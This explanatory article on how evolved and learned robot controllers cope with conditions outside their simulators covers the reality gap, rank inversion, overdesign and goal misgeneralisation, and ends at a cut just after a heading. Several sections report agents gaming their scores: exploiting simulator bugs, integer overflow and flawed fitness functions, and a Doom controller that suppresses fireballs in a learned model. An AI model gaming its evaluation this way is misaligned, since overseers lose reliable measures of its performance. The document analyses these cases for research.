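# Out-of-distribution robustness through evolution: how well agents evolved in simulation cope with conditions they were not evolved for

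## What it means for an evolved agent to meet new conditions

Evolutionary robotics uses a computer version of natural selection to produce robot controllers, and sometimes whole robot bodies. A controller is the program or neural network that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Groups in the United States, Switzerland, Britain and Italy founded the field in the early 1990s, and some of them evolved controllers directly on hardware. This was slow. *Evolutionary Robotics* (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016) reports runs of up to ten days on the Khepera, a small wheeled robot. Most researchers therefore evolve controllers in a simulator and transfer only the finished ones to a robot.

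An evolved controller often performs worse in conditions that its simulator did not contain. Conditions are out of distribution when they fall outside the range that occurred during evolution or are of a different kind. An agent is robust to such conditions to the extent that it still performs well in them.

### How an agent evolves in a simulator

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, built a small four-legged robot whose simple controller makes it a good example. They used a robotics kit with eight motors, each of which swings back and forth in a sine wave once a second. Two numbers between 0 and 1 control the waves of all eight motors. One shifts the middle position of the swing, and the other sets its width. These two numbers are the robot's genome, the description that evolution copies and alters. When the controller is a neural network, the genome is usually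 a much longer list of all the connection strengths. The robot's fitness, the score the algorithm uses for selection, is the distance it covers in ten seconds.

An evolutionary algorithm for this robot runs as follows.

1. It creates a population of genomes at random, say 40 pairs of numbers.
2. It builds a controller from each genome and lets the simulated robot walk for ten seconds.
3. It records the distance covered as that genome's fitness.
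4. It keeps the genomes that walked furthest as parents and drops most of the others (selection).
5. It copies the parents with small random changes to their numbers, and often mixes the numbers of two parents (variation).
6. The copies form the next generation, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

Mouret and colleagues ran their own version, which also scored candidates on a second objective, with 40 genomes for 200 generations, or about 8,000 walks. The walking alone would take a real robot 22 hours, and someone would have to carry it back to the start after each walk.

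Selection in this loop depends only on the final score. A gait that gains 300 millimetres because the simulator miscalculates how feet grip the floor beats a gait that works by sound physics. Mouret and colleagues point out that engineers who design a gait by hand tend to know where their simulator is unreliable and avoid those areas, but an optimisation algorithm has no way to avoid them unless someone builds that knowledge in.

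Gradient-based reinforcement learning, the more common way to train agents today, usually improves a single neural network that picks its actions with some randomness. After a batch of trials, the algorithm calculates whether making each connection slightly stronger or weaker would have made the well-rewarded actions more likely, then shifts each connection a little in that direction. This calculation requires a network whose output probabilities change smoothly with its connections, and it works best when rewards are spread through the trial. Evolution needs only one total score per controller, so it can work on a computer program, a body plan or a network whose wiring changes from parent to child, but it usually needs many more trials.

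Evolution and gradient-based learning are not sharply distinct. An evolution strategy, for instance, moves one list of parameters towards the random perturbations of it that scored well, which amounts to estimating a gradient by sampling. Controllers trained with gradients are also vulnerable to faults in the simulator. Mouret and colleagues observe that optimisation algorithms other than evolution have the same problem.

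### Four ways in which conditions can be new

*How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Pinville, Koos and colleagues, 2011) defines a context as one complete set of values for a task's parameters, such as the robot's starting position and the size of the room. Suppose the four-legged robot evolves in contexts with two parameters, the friction and slope of the floor. The simulator draws the friction at random between 0.5 and 0.9 and the slope between 0 and 5 degrees.

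The mildest kind of new condition is another draw from the distribution the agent evolved on. For example, the robot might meet a floor with friction 0.63 and a slope of 2 degrees, a combination that never came up during evolution but easily could have. This is not strictly out of distribution, but a controller can still fail on it if evolution sampled too few contexts. Researchers have often sampled very few. Pinville and colleagues tabulated twelve earlier works in the field and found that none scored a controller on more than ten contexts at a time, and six used only one.

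A known parameter can also take a value outside the range used during evolution, as when the robot walks onto wet tiles with friction 0.2. The simulator could have represented wet tiles, but the experimenters did not include them. They can easily test how the controller copes with them before deployment. Pinville and colleagues use "robustness" only for coping with small departures, such as sensor noise or a nearby starting position, and "generalisation" for the wider ability to cope with any change, including a room that doubles in size. Many other authors use the two words interchangeably.

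The reality gap can appear even when real conditions are well inside the evolved range. Here the real floor has friction 0.7 and no slope, but the robot still moves differently than in simulation because the simulator computes the wrong motion from the right parameters. Mouret and colleagues traced most of the gap on their robot to slipping feet, which the simulator's contact model did not reproduce finely enough, and to fast, unstable gaits, in which small errors grow. Because the genome had only two numbers, they could map the whole range of possible controllers, using 5,500 walks in simulation and 5,500 on the real robot. The simulated map had four main fitness peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one that mattered. The high-fitness regions of the two maps overlapped in a small zone.

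Lastly, something may happen that nobody modelled. For example, a cable may wrap around a leg, or the leg may snap off, and the simulator has no parameter for either. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. With known unknowns, the objective and the possible states are clear in advance. Unknown unknowns, also called Knightian uncertainty, were never part of the problem as specified.

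Which category a condition falls into depends on what the engineers thought of. If they simulate missing legs during evolution, a snapped leg becomes a fresh draw. The reality gap is also easier to find than an unmodelled event. Slipping feet show up in the first afternoon of tests on the real robot because it slips at every step, while an accident may not happen during testing.

### Transfer loss and rank inversion

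Write S(c) for the performance of a controller c in simulation and D(c) for its performance in deployment, on the same measure. Its transfer loss is

L(c) = S(c) − D(c).

*Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) calls this quantity the performance drop and uses it to compare design methods. A method with a smaller drop crosses the reality gap better.

Here are two controllers for the four-legged robot, with distances in millimetres.

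| Controller | Simulation, S | Real robot, D | Transfer loss, L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,294 | 411 | 883 |
| B | 950 | 920 | 30 |

The figures for A are averages measured by Mouret and colleagues, who evolved controllers in simulation ten times and tested the best one from each run on the robot. The distances the robot covered varied widely, with a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, so A represents controllers that performed very differently on the robot. B is invented but realistic, since the same researchers found many controllers that covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot.

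In simulation A beats B by 344 millimetres. On the real robot B beats A by 509. Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, call such a reversal a rank inversion. A little algebra gives the condition for it. If A is ahead in simulation, it falls behind in deployment exactly when

L(A) − L(B) > S(A) − S(B),

that is, when A's extra loss exceeds its lead. In the example the extra loss is 853 and the lead 344. Had both controllers lost 883 millimetres, the simulator would still have picked the right one. Uneven losses do the damage, and they do it at the heart of the method, because selection consists of ranking candidates by their simulated scores.

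Rank inversions are common, at least in swarm robotics, where many small robots work on a task together. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, about half of them evolved neural networks, and compared their simulated and real scores in 43,520 pairs. The controller that scored higher in the simulator where both had originated was also better on real robots in only 47% of pairs, slightly worse than chance. Many pairs came from the same family of design methods and performed about equally well in reality, so the better controller was hard to pick and a wrong choice made little difference. Even so, choosing by simulator score would have lost, on average, 26% of the better controller's real performance. All the controllers came from one simulator and ran on one type of robot, so the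 percentages may not hold for walking machines.

A controller can have a small transfer loss and still perform badly. A robot that stands still both in the simulator and on the floor has a loss of zero. The loss can even be negative. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), robots that had learned by imitation, without evolution, did better in reality than in simulation on a mission called "controlled speed". The loss can also change during a run. Past some point, further evolution raises S and lowers D, an effect swarm researchers call overdesign. A controller therefore has to be judged by D itself, with L used to measure how far the simulated result differed from the real one.

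### A fixed agent, an adapting agent and a lineage

People use "robust" to mean quite different things. Controller B is robust in the plainest sense, because its two numbers never change after deployment and the robot walks on its first attempt. One can test this by putting the robot down in the new conditions and measuring how well it walks.

An agent that adapts may do badly at first and then recover. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, describe a six-legged robot for which an evolutionary algorithm had produced thousands of gaits in simulation. The researchers then damaged the real robot. For every kind of damage they tried, a search through the stored gaits needed only about a dozen tests on the robot to find one that worked well. This is striking because the gaits had evolved only with an intact body, but some of the tests went badly. A failed test wastes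 a few seconds on a laboratory floor but could destroy the robot at the top of a staircase. A fair measure of an adapting agent therefore includes the number of attempts it needs and the harm it does or suffers in the meantime.

A population, or a lineage of parents and offspring, can be robust even if most of its members are not. If a hundred variants of the four-legged robot are put on an ice rink, ninety-five might fall and break, leaving five to supply the genomes for the next hundred. After several rounds of this, most of the robots can walk on ice, so the lineage has coped even though most of the first batch failed. Much of the robustness people admire in living things belongs to populations or lineages, so it is weak evidence that a single agent sent out alone will cope with new conditions.

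Evolution in a simulator normally ends with the best individual copied to the robot and the rest of the population deleted, so nothing is left to evolve further if conditions change. An exception is embodied evolution, in which robots run the algorithm as a group while they work, passing genomes to one another. Silva and colleagues caution that its benefits depend on how often the robots meet, which may be rarely in a large or open environment.

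### Evolution without a population

Since about 2025 the word "evolution" has also become common in work on language-model agents, in which a large language model plans and acts, often with the help of software tools. Most of that work uses the word more broadly, for agents that improve themselves. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that changes its own parameters, context, tools or structure, based on its own experience or feedback, to do better in future. It writes this step as f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, where Π is the current system, τ the record of what it did, r the feedback and Π′ the revised system. The function revises a single system, so the definition requires neither a population nor selection among rivals. Methods that do keep a population are only one of the survey's three families, alongside learning from rewards and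 learning from demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) uses the term just as broadly, for autonomous adaptation and continuous self-improvement.

Such a system is an adapting agent in the terms used above. If it copes well with new tasks, that is evidence for adaptation after deployment, but it is little evidence about whether selection within a population produces robust agents, unless the system breeds and selects variants of itself.

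### Six views on what to do

IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université libre de Bruxelles, argues in its press release *Neuro-evolutionary Robotics* that evolution overfits the simulator, and that designers should use a less powerful method that does worse in simulation but generalises better. Other researchers keep the search at full power and vary the simulator instead, expecting that a controller that works under enough random settings will also work in the real world. Advocates of co-evolution want opponents and environments to evolve with the agents, so that the tests get harder as the agents improve. Researchers who work on adaptation doubt that any controller fixed in advance will be enough, and build agents that keep changing after deployment. Proponents of open-ended evolution take the more radical view that no set of conditions anticipated by designers can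 be enough, and want evolution to keep generating new problems as well as new solutions. Sceptics about evolution answer that gradient training on a broad enough range of tasks produces robust agents without it.

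## How evolved agents fail outside their simulator

The six views differ on how to remedy the same failures. An inaccurate simulator causes many of them, but an agent can also fail when its simulator was accurate or when it evolved without one.

### Selection favours the simulator's mistakes

Suppose an evolutionary algorithm compares 1,000 controllers, each of which would score exactly 50 points on the real robot. The simulator's score for each controller is slightly off by a fixed amount, because it gives one gait too much grip, for instance, and makes another drag too heavily. Say these errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, so that the simulator is right on average. But the algorithm keeps the controller with the highest score, and the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The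 winner therefore scores about 50 + 3.24 × 5 ≈ 66 in simulation but 50 on the robot, and this transfer loss of 16 points comes entirely from the simulator error that made it win.

A longer search increases this overestimate. The best of 10 such controllers would look about 8 points better than it is, and the best of 10,000 would look about 19 points better.

Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 5 points, independent of the simulator's errors, the standard deviation of the simulated scores is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points, and the winner of 1,000 scores about 23 points above average. Half of that lead is real, so selection has found a good controller, but the other half is error, so the simulator overstates the controller's performance by about 11 points. Late in a run, when the surviving controllers are nearly equal in quality, a larger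 share of the difference between their scores is error. This may help explain why the simulator ranked Ligot and Birattari's swarm controllers no better than chance.

Running the winner through the simulator again helps if its score varies from run to run, for example because the simulator adds random noise to the sensors. Averaging 25 runs would cut a standard deviation of 5 points to 1, and the winner's false lead from 16 points to about 3. But if the simulator has the wrong equation for friction, the error is the same in every run, and the winner scores 66 each time. The error shows up only on the real robot or in a second simulator built differently enough not to share it.

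The error can exceed sixteen points. The 1,000 controllers in the example are drawn independently, whereas evolved offspring inherit most of their parents' genome and, with it, much of the error that favoured the parents, and each generation can add to that error.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate the video game Doom. One network compressed each frame and another predicted what would come next. Ha and Schmidhuber then used an evolution strategy to produce a small controller entirely inside this learned copy. The controller scored well, but in some runs it did so by moving in a way that stopped the copy's monsters from ever shooting a fireball. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements put it out. Movement has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained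 that such a controller steers into situations far from the training data, where the networks' predictions are wrong. They had also given the controller access to the copy's internal memory, which made the copy's flaws easier to exploit.

### Bugs and badly chosen scores

A simulator bug can greatly raise an agent's score, and a search that tries thousands of variants has a good chance of finding one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field, many of them about bugs. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks to swim in simulated water. His simulator calculated motion in short steps, using a simple method whose errors built up when something moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, gained energy from the accumulating errors and shot through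 the water. In 1997 Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and became suspicious when near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the force became too large for the program to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

In other cases the physics is sound but the fitness function is flawed. When Sims wanted creatures that could walk, he scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some with a somersault to carry them further. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before he began to measure. Krcah later evolved creatures to jump and had to revise his fitness function more than once. He first rewarded the height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved.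 He then rewarded the height reached by the block that had started lowest. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first, swung its foot into the air and reached almost ten times the previous score.

These two kinds of exploit differ in their transfer loss. The twitching swimmer would get nowhere in real water, so its loss would be large and the first test would reveal the problem. A tall robot would fall over in reality much as it did in simulation, so its loss would be close to zero, which means that even a perfect simulator doesn't protect against a bad fitness function.

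Gradient-trained agents also exploit bugs. In one of the newer cases that Dharna and colleagues describe, the seekers in a game of hide-and-seek learned to stand on a box and surf it to the hiders' shelter, because the physics engine let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Both collections consist of stories that researchers found memorable, so they are evidence that such exploits happen in many kinds of system but can't be used to estimate how often they happen. Lehman and colleagues do judge that evolution probably surprises its users most often through a mismatch between the score and what the users intended.

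### Reliance on incidental features

Evolved agents can also exploit regularities that the experimenters didn't intend. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. Several of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. According to Lehman and colleagues, the experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by reversing whatever it had done last. The experimenters solved the problem by shuffling the order. A program evolved against a single opponent can similarly come to depend on that opponent's habits.

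Evolving on real hardware does not avoid this problem, even though real physics contains no modelling errors. The classic evidence is Adrian Thompson's experiment with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rewire. Thompson evolved these connections to make a circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and scored the candidates on the chip itself. After 5,000 generations, he had a circuit that told the two apart perfectly.

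Lehman and colleagues recount that Thompson's evolved circuit worked only at the temperatures of the laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of its particular chip. It performed worse when Thompson disabled elements that weren't connected to the main circuit, apparently because they had been influencing it through electromagnetic coupling, which a human designer would be unlikely to think of using. Since components differ slightly between chips, and even between parts of one chip, the same wiring in another place makes a physically different circuit that selection had never tested.

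Bird and Layzell had a similar problem in 2002, in a case that Dharna and colleagues include. They tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25,000 cycles per second, and deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set the rhythm. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score without oscillating steadily. It worked as a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals happened to be stable during the two milliseconds of measurement. The score was flawed here too, but the circuit would also have lost its signal in a room without those computers.

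In both experiments, the circuits evolved on the hardware they would run on, so there was no reality gap in the usual sense. But the conditions they evolved in lacked variety. If every candidate runs at about the same temperature and next to the same computers, a circuit that needs those conditions scores as well as one that doesn't.

### A gap that differs from body to body

Engineers with a single robot can measure how far it falls short of the simulation and adjust the simulator until the two agree. This is much harder when evolution also changes the body. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024) built six evolved robots with different combinations of parts, including wheels and legs. Each robot had to explore a walled arena about two metres across, and its fitness was the share of the 64 floor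 tiles it visited. The robots scored similarly in simulation, between 0.21 and 0.28, or about 14 to 18 tiles.

On the real floor, legged robots did better on average than wheeled robots, although their results varied more from trial to trial. The tiles did not meet perfectly, and the wheels kept catching on the edges, which the legs handled better. Because the two types had scored so closely in simulation, their ranking on the real floor depended almost entirely on how much performance each lost in the transfer.

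Because the losses are so uneven, a correction measured on a wheeled robot would be wrong for a legged one. A more accurate model of the tile edges would have helped here, but the next generation of robots may touch the floor differently. Buchanan and colleagues cite earlier work in which robots that dragged themselves along had a larger gap between simulation and reality than robots that walked.

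Their remedy was to let each robot relearn. They tried 100 small variations of its controller on the real robot, then tested the best one ten more times. The further tests matter because the best of 100 noisy trials is likely to be a lucky one. All six robots improved, and the wheeled ones seemed to gain most. This makes it awkward to choose which robots should have offspring, because selecting before relearning would probably favour legs and selecting afterwards would probably favour wheels. We can't conclude from six robots on one floor whether legs transfer better in general, but they do show that robots with almost the same simulated fitness can have quite different gaps.

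Measuring the gap for each robot body is also slow. The group's automated workshop took about four hours on average to print one body, and only 11 of 20 assemblies were completed without a fault. The group estimates that a run of 1,000 robots would take 23 months with one workshop and one printer.

### Skill that carries over to the wrong goal

In most cases so far, the agent would stop working when conditions changed. An agent may also keep its skill but use it to pursue a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this failure experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still made their way skilfully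 to the right-hand end and generally ignored it.

The CoinRun agents scored badly even though their reward function was correct, since it rewarded only getting the coin. Goal misgeneralisation therefore differs from the exploits above, in which agents such as Sims's falling creatures scored highly on a flawed measure. Going right earned the same reward as getting the coin as long as both led to the same place, and it was apparently easier to learn. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often.

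Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. Let τ be the path an agent takes in the new environment. They compare two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The left-hand probability, p_agt, is that of the path if some goal-seeking agent produced it, averaged over possible reward functions R with weights η(R). The right-hand one is the probability of the path if it came from an arbitrary fixed policy d, with no goal assumed. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if p_agt is larger on average but the agent's reward is low. In a small grid world, the test correctly classed an agent that walked to the goal's old position as goal-directed, and an agent that got stuck as not goal-directed. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also never formally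 specifies how low a "low" reward has to be.

More recent experiments have looked at how much variety is needed to prevent the failure. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes and the maximum score in any maze is 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can still produce it. The researchers first used domain randomisation, which draws each training level at random from a fixed distribution. In two of their three environments, the wrong goal persisted until it called for different behaviour from the right one in about 10% of levels. In the third, 1% was enough.

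They then tried methods that keep returning to levels with high regret, where the agent scores far below the best achievable score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is not in the corner, so such levels come up more often. In the corner maze, every version worked when only 1% of levels were separating levels. Most versions still failed when those levels were rare enough, and the most reliable one needed the exact best achievable score. In a game with keys and chests, one version that had to estimate that score did worse than plain domain randomisation.

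Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked which goal an agent will pursue when several fit its training. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, most of them on two different objects in succession, and then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 new environments. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the earlier stage of training persisted through the later one. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in a similar maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature matters more evidently depends on details of the task and the training.

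*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralisation weak. It argued that in realistic settings a system with the wrong goal often performs visibly badly, so nobody is likely to deploy it. The later experiments are more systematic, but they still use small mazes, so they only partly answer this objection.

All the agents in these experiments were trained with gradient methods. Langosco and colleagues mention evolution only as an analogy, in that natural selection rewards reproduction but produced humans who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. The same mechanism should apply to evolution in a simulator. While the coin is always on the right, a controller that runs right earns the same fitness as one that looks for the coin, so selection favours neither. The networks that alternated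 between eating and refusing come close to being an example, but they had acquired a rhythm rather than a different goal. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore plausible in evolved agents, but these experiments did not test for it. A direct test would be to evolve controllers on CoinRun with the coin fixed in place and then move it.

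## The view that evolution overfits and should be given less freedom

Mauro Birattari, Antoine Ligot, Gianpiero Francesca and colleagues at IRIDIA in Brussels treat the reality gap as a problem of generalisation. In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. The group thinks an evolved controller overfits to accidental features of its simulator in the same way. They want better simulators, but since no simulator will ever be perfect, they also narrow the range of controllers that the search can produce.

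### Bias and variance

Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016), in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, base the argument on an older result about prediction. Suppose a model learns from a random sample of examples and then predicts a quantity whose true value is y. A different sample would have produced a slightly different prediction ŷ. Averaged over all possible samples, the squared error has two parts:

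E[(ŷ − y)²] = (E[ŷ] − y)² + E[(ŷ − E[ŷ])²].

The first part is the squared bias, where the bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much the predictions scatter from sample to sample.

Suppose the true value is 10, and a simple model trained on four different samples predicts 7, 8, 7 and 8. Its average is 7.5, so the squared bias is 6.25, the variance 0.25 and the mean squared error 6.5. A more flexible model predicts 6, 14, 5 and 15. Its average is right, but its variance, and so its error, is 20.5. The simple model does better even though its predictions are always too low. Simplifying it further would eventually add more squared bias than it removed variance, so the error is lowest at some intermediate complexity.

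In the analogy with robots, the simulator supplies the training examples and the real world supplies the new ones. A neural network that can represent many behaviours has low bias and high variance.

The 1,000 imaginary controllers from the previous section show how a restriction could help. When their true scores and the simulator's errors both had a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner scored about 73 in simulation and 61 on the robot. If the designers allow only behaviours that the simulator models well, and this cuts the standard deviation of the errors to 1 point, the winner scores about 67 in simulation and 66 on the robot. The restriction improves the winner's score on the robot by 4 or 5 points, even though its simulated score is lower, but it stops being worthwhile if it also lowers the controllers' average true score by more than that.

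The analogy is loose in one respect, because the formula describes models trained on random samples. Larger samples reduce the variance, but extra runs do not correct a simulator's systematic errors. Birattari and colleagues presented the application to robots as a hypothesis, and the group has tested it in several experiments.

### How Chocolate restricts the search

*AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the group's best-known method, Chocolate. It designs controllers for the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot seven centimetres across. The controllers are finite-state machines, programs that are in one of a few states at a time and switch between them when set conditions are met.

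Chocolate assembles these machines from twelve predefined modules. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, approach a light, avoid a light, approach other robots and move away from them. The other six are conditions for changing state, such as a black floor, a certain number of neighbours or chance. A machine can have up to four states, with up to four transitions out of each.

Suppose the robots have to gather on a black spot. In one state machine that Chocolate could build, the robot starts by approaching its neighbours, then switches to a second state and stops when its floor sensors detect black. Ten times a second, it then has a one-in-four chance of setting off again, and it also sets off if the floor turns grey. Chocolate chooses the states, the transitions and the numbers.

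It does this with an algorithm called Iterated F-Race. The algorithm draws candidate machines at random and runs them all from the same series of starting positions. After each round, a statistical test removes any candidate that is clearly worse than another. The algorithm then draws new candidates close to the survivors and races those, repeating the process until it has used up its budget of simulations. This resembles evolution, which also scores a population and varies the better members. The main difference from evolving a neural network is what the search can build. A network computes the wheel speeds directly from the sensor readings, whereas a Chocolate robot can only do one of six things that somebody has programmed.

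Francesca and colleagues also tested the effect of restricting human designers. Five doctoral researchers, who did not know which methods would compete, each devised a task for 20 e-pucks. They then designed controllers for one another's tasks, with four hours per task and only the simulator for testing. Their controllers performed better on the real robots when they had to use the twelve modules than when they could write any program they liked, which they had not expected. Vanilla, an earlier method with the same modules and a cruder search, beat both the unrestricted humans and evolved neural networks. Chocolate beat Vanilla and the restricted humans.

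Chocolate's lead over Vanilla means that a stronger search improved the real robots' performance, so a strong search isn't harmful in itself. It seems to do harm when the search space contains many controllers that exploit the simulator.

Modules do not guarantee a good transfer, however, because a module that relies on a badly simulated sensor will itself behave differently on real robots. In one task, the robots had to spread out while staying close enough to form a connected network. The evolved neural networks did better than Vanilla on this task, and even Chocolate performed noticeably differently in simulation and reality. Francesca and colleagues suspect that the cause is the circuit board that measures the distance to other robots, which is imprecise and sensitive to battery level and light.

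### Nine kinds of evolved network and a random walk

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of the Brussels view in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. They compared nine methods of evolving neural networks to find out whether more advanced ones would transfer better than a basic one.

The basic method, EvoStick, keeps the best 20 of 100 networks in each generation and replaces the other 80 with mutated copies of them. Four methods used the evolution strategies CMA-ES and xNES, which also learn which parameters to change together. Each strategy evolved networks with and without a hidden layer of nodes between the sensors and the wheels. The remaining four were versions of NEAT, which evolves a network's wiring as well as its connection strengths. Hasselmann and colleagues added Chocolate and a simple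 random walk for comparison.

All the methods had to produce controllers for a swarm of 20 e-pucks to carry out five missions in a twelve-sided arena of about five square metres.

| Mission | What the robots had to do | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| XOR-aggregation | Gather on one of two black areas | 180 s |
| Homing | Gather on a black area at the far end | 120 s |
| Foraging | Travel back and forth between black food areas and a white nest | 180 s |
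| Shelter | Gather in a shelter with walls on three sides | 180 s |
| Directional gate | Pass through a gate from north to south, with a penalty for going the wrong way | 120 s |

Every method except the random walk produced ten controllers for each mission, for a total of 450 evolved networks and 50 Chocolate machines. Each design run could use up to 200,000 simulations, and nobody adjusted the methods for individual missions. All the methods used the same simulator, with noise and random starting conditions, which are the standard precautions against the reality gap.

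In simulation, all nine kinds of network clearly beat the random walk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, they did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The small differences among the networks in simulation disappeared, so the sophisticated methods had no practical advantage over EvoStick. Chocolate also lost some performance, but much less, and its robots still carried out the missions satisfactorily.

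Hasselmann and colleagues observed some of what went wrong. Simulated robots slipped past each other and along the walls, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. The simulated robots also moved in orderly circles, but some real e-pucks followed squashed, irregular paths because e-pucks differ slightly in their sensors and motors. Both problems got worse when the robots crowded together.

The random walk served partly as a check on the simulator. A robot following it drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random length of time and drives on. No algorithm had tuned this behaviour in simulation, so it could not have overfitted. If the simulated robots had been too fast, or the arena the wrong size, the random walk would probably have scored differently in reality, but its score hardly changed. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the simulator was reasonably faithful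 and that the networks failed because they had overfitted it.

However, the check covers only part of the simulator. A random walker doesn't use the light, floor or neighbour sensors, and it turns away from whatever it meets. The simulator can model such a robot accurately and still be wrong about a crowd pushing against a wall, which is where the evolved networks had trouble. Chocolate is the stronger check because its robots used all those sensors and still performed well.

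### When longer evolution makes the robots worse

If evolved controllers overfit, evolving them for longer should eventually make them perform worse. Birattari and colleagues looked for this effect in 2016. They used EvoStick to evolve networks for 20 e-pucks that had to gather on one of two black areas. The score was the fraction of the robots on the more crowded area after four minutes.

Birattari and colleagues ran EvoStick 30 times for 256 generations and saved the best network at generations 4, 16, 64 and 256. They tested each of the 120 networks once in simulation and once on the robots. Between generations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell on the robots, and both changes were statistically significant. They named this effect overdesign.

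Their result favours early stopping, an old technique in machine learning. Engineers set aside some examples, check the model on them during training and stop when its error on them begins to rise. The equivalent for a swarm would be to test it regularly on real robots, which is slow, or in a second simulator not used in the design, which Ligot calls a pseudo-reality. The experiment does not show when designers should stop. It covered one method and one task, with only four points along the way, and Birattari and colleagues call it preliminary.

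Overdesign also complicates the 2021 comparison. EvoStick normally tests each of its 100 networks ten times per generation, so a budget of 200,000 simulations lasts about 200 generations. In the earlier experiment, the real robots got worse after generation 64, far sooner than that. Some of the networks that barely beat a random walk may have been better earlier in their runs. Hasselmann and colleagues list early stopping among the techniques that might help, but say it needs more research.

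Independent evidence comes from walking and crawling robots in Amsterdam. Van Diggelen's *Robots Need Some Education* (2025) includes a study, first published with five colleagues in 2021, of how the gap between simulation and reality changes as gaits evolve. The group evolved controllers for six robot bodies, including Gecko, Snake and Spider, which had themselves evolved in simulation. For each body, they ran evolution 31 times, selecting for speed over 100 generations of 60 candidates. At every tenth generation, they tested the median of the 31 best controllers three times on the real robot.

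The gap tended to widen on all six bodies, but mostly by a small amount and not very consistently. It widened fastest on the Salamander, by about one centimetre per second over the 100 generations. A straight line explained 56% of the variation in the Salamander's results, but 0.3% for another robot, Blokky. With Gecko, Snake and Spider, the real robots kept up with the simulation at first and fell behind around generation 50. Evolution hardly improved how Blokky and Stingray performed on the real floor.

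The gap can widen without overdesign. If the simulated speed rises while the real speed stays the same, the gap widens and the extra generations are wasted, but the real robot is no worse. The fitted lines describe only the gap, so they are better evidence that late gains in simulation often don't transfer to the real robot than that those gains make it worse.

One of the Amsterdam results seems to contradict the Brussels explanation, under which the best controller from all 31 runs should have overfitted most because it had the highest simulated score. It lost no more speed on the real robots than the median controllers did, and the group took this as a sign that overfitting did not cause the gap. Yet they also attribute the gap's later widening in Gecko, Snake and Spider to overfitting. They tested only one best controller per body, three times each, which is too little evidence to settle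 the question.

The bodies made a clearer difference. Gecko and Spider, which walk on four legs, had average gaps of about one centimetre per second, while the other four robots averaged about two. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest filtering out bodies and movements that tend to transfer badly before anyone builds them, which would restrict evolution without hand-written behaviours. As a trial, they evolved bodies and controllers together and penalised vertical movement. The population shifted towards bodies with smaller predicted gaps, but those predictions were based on only six robots. The penalty is also a strange choice, since Gecko and Spider had smaller gaps when they moved up and down more.

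### What restriction costs

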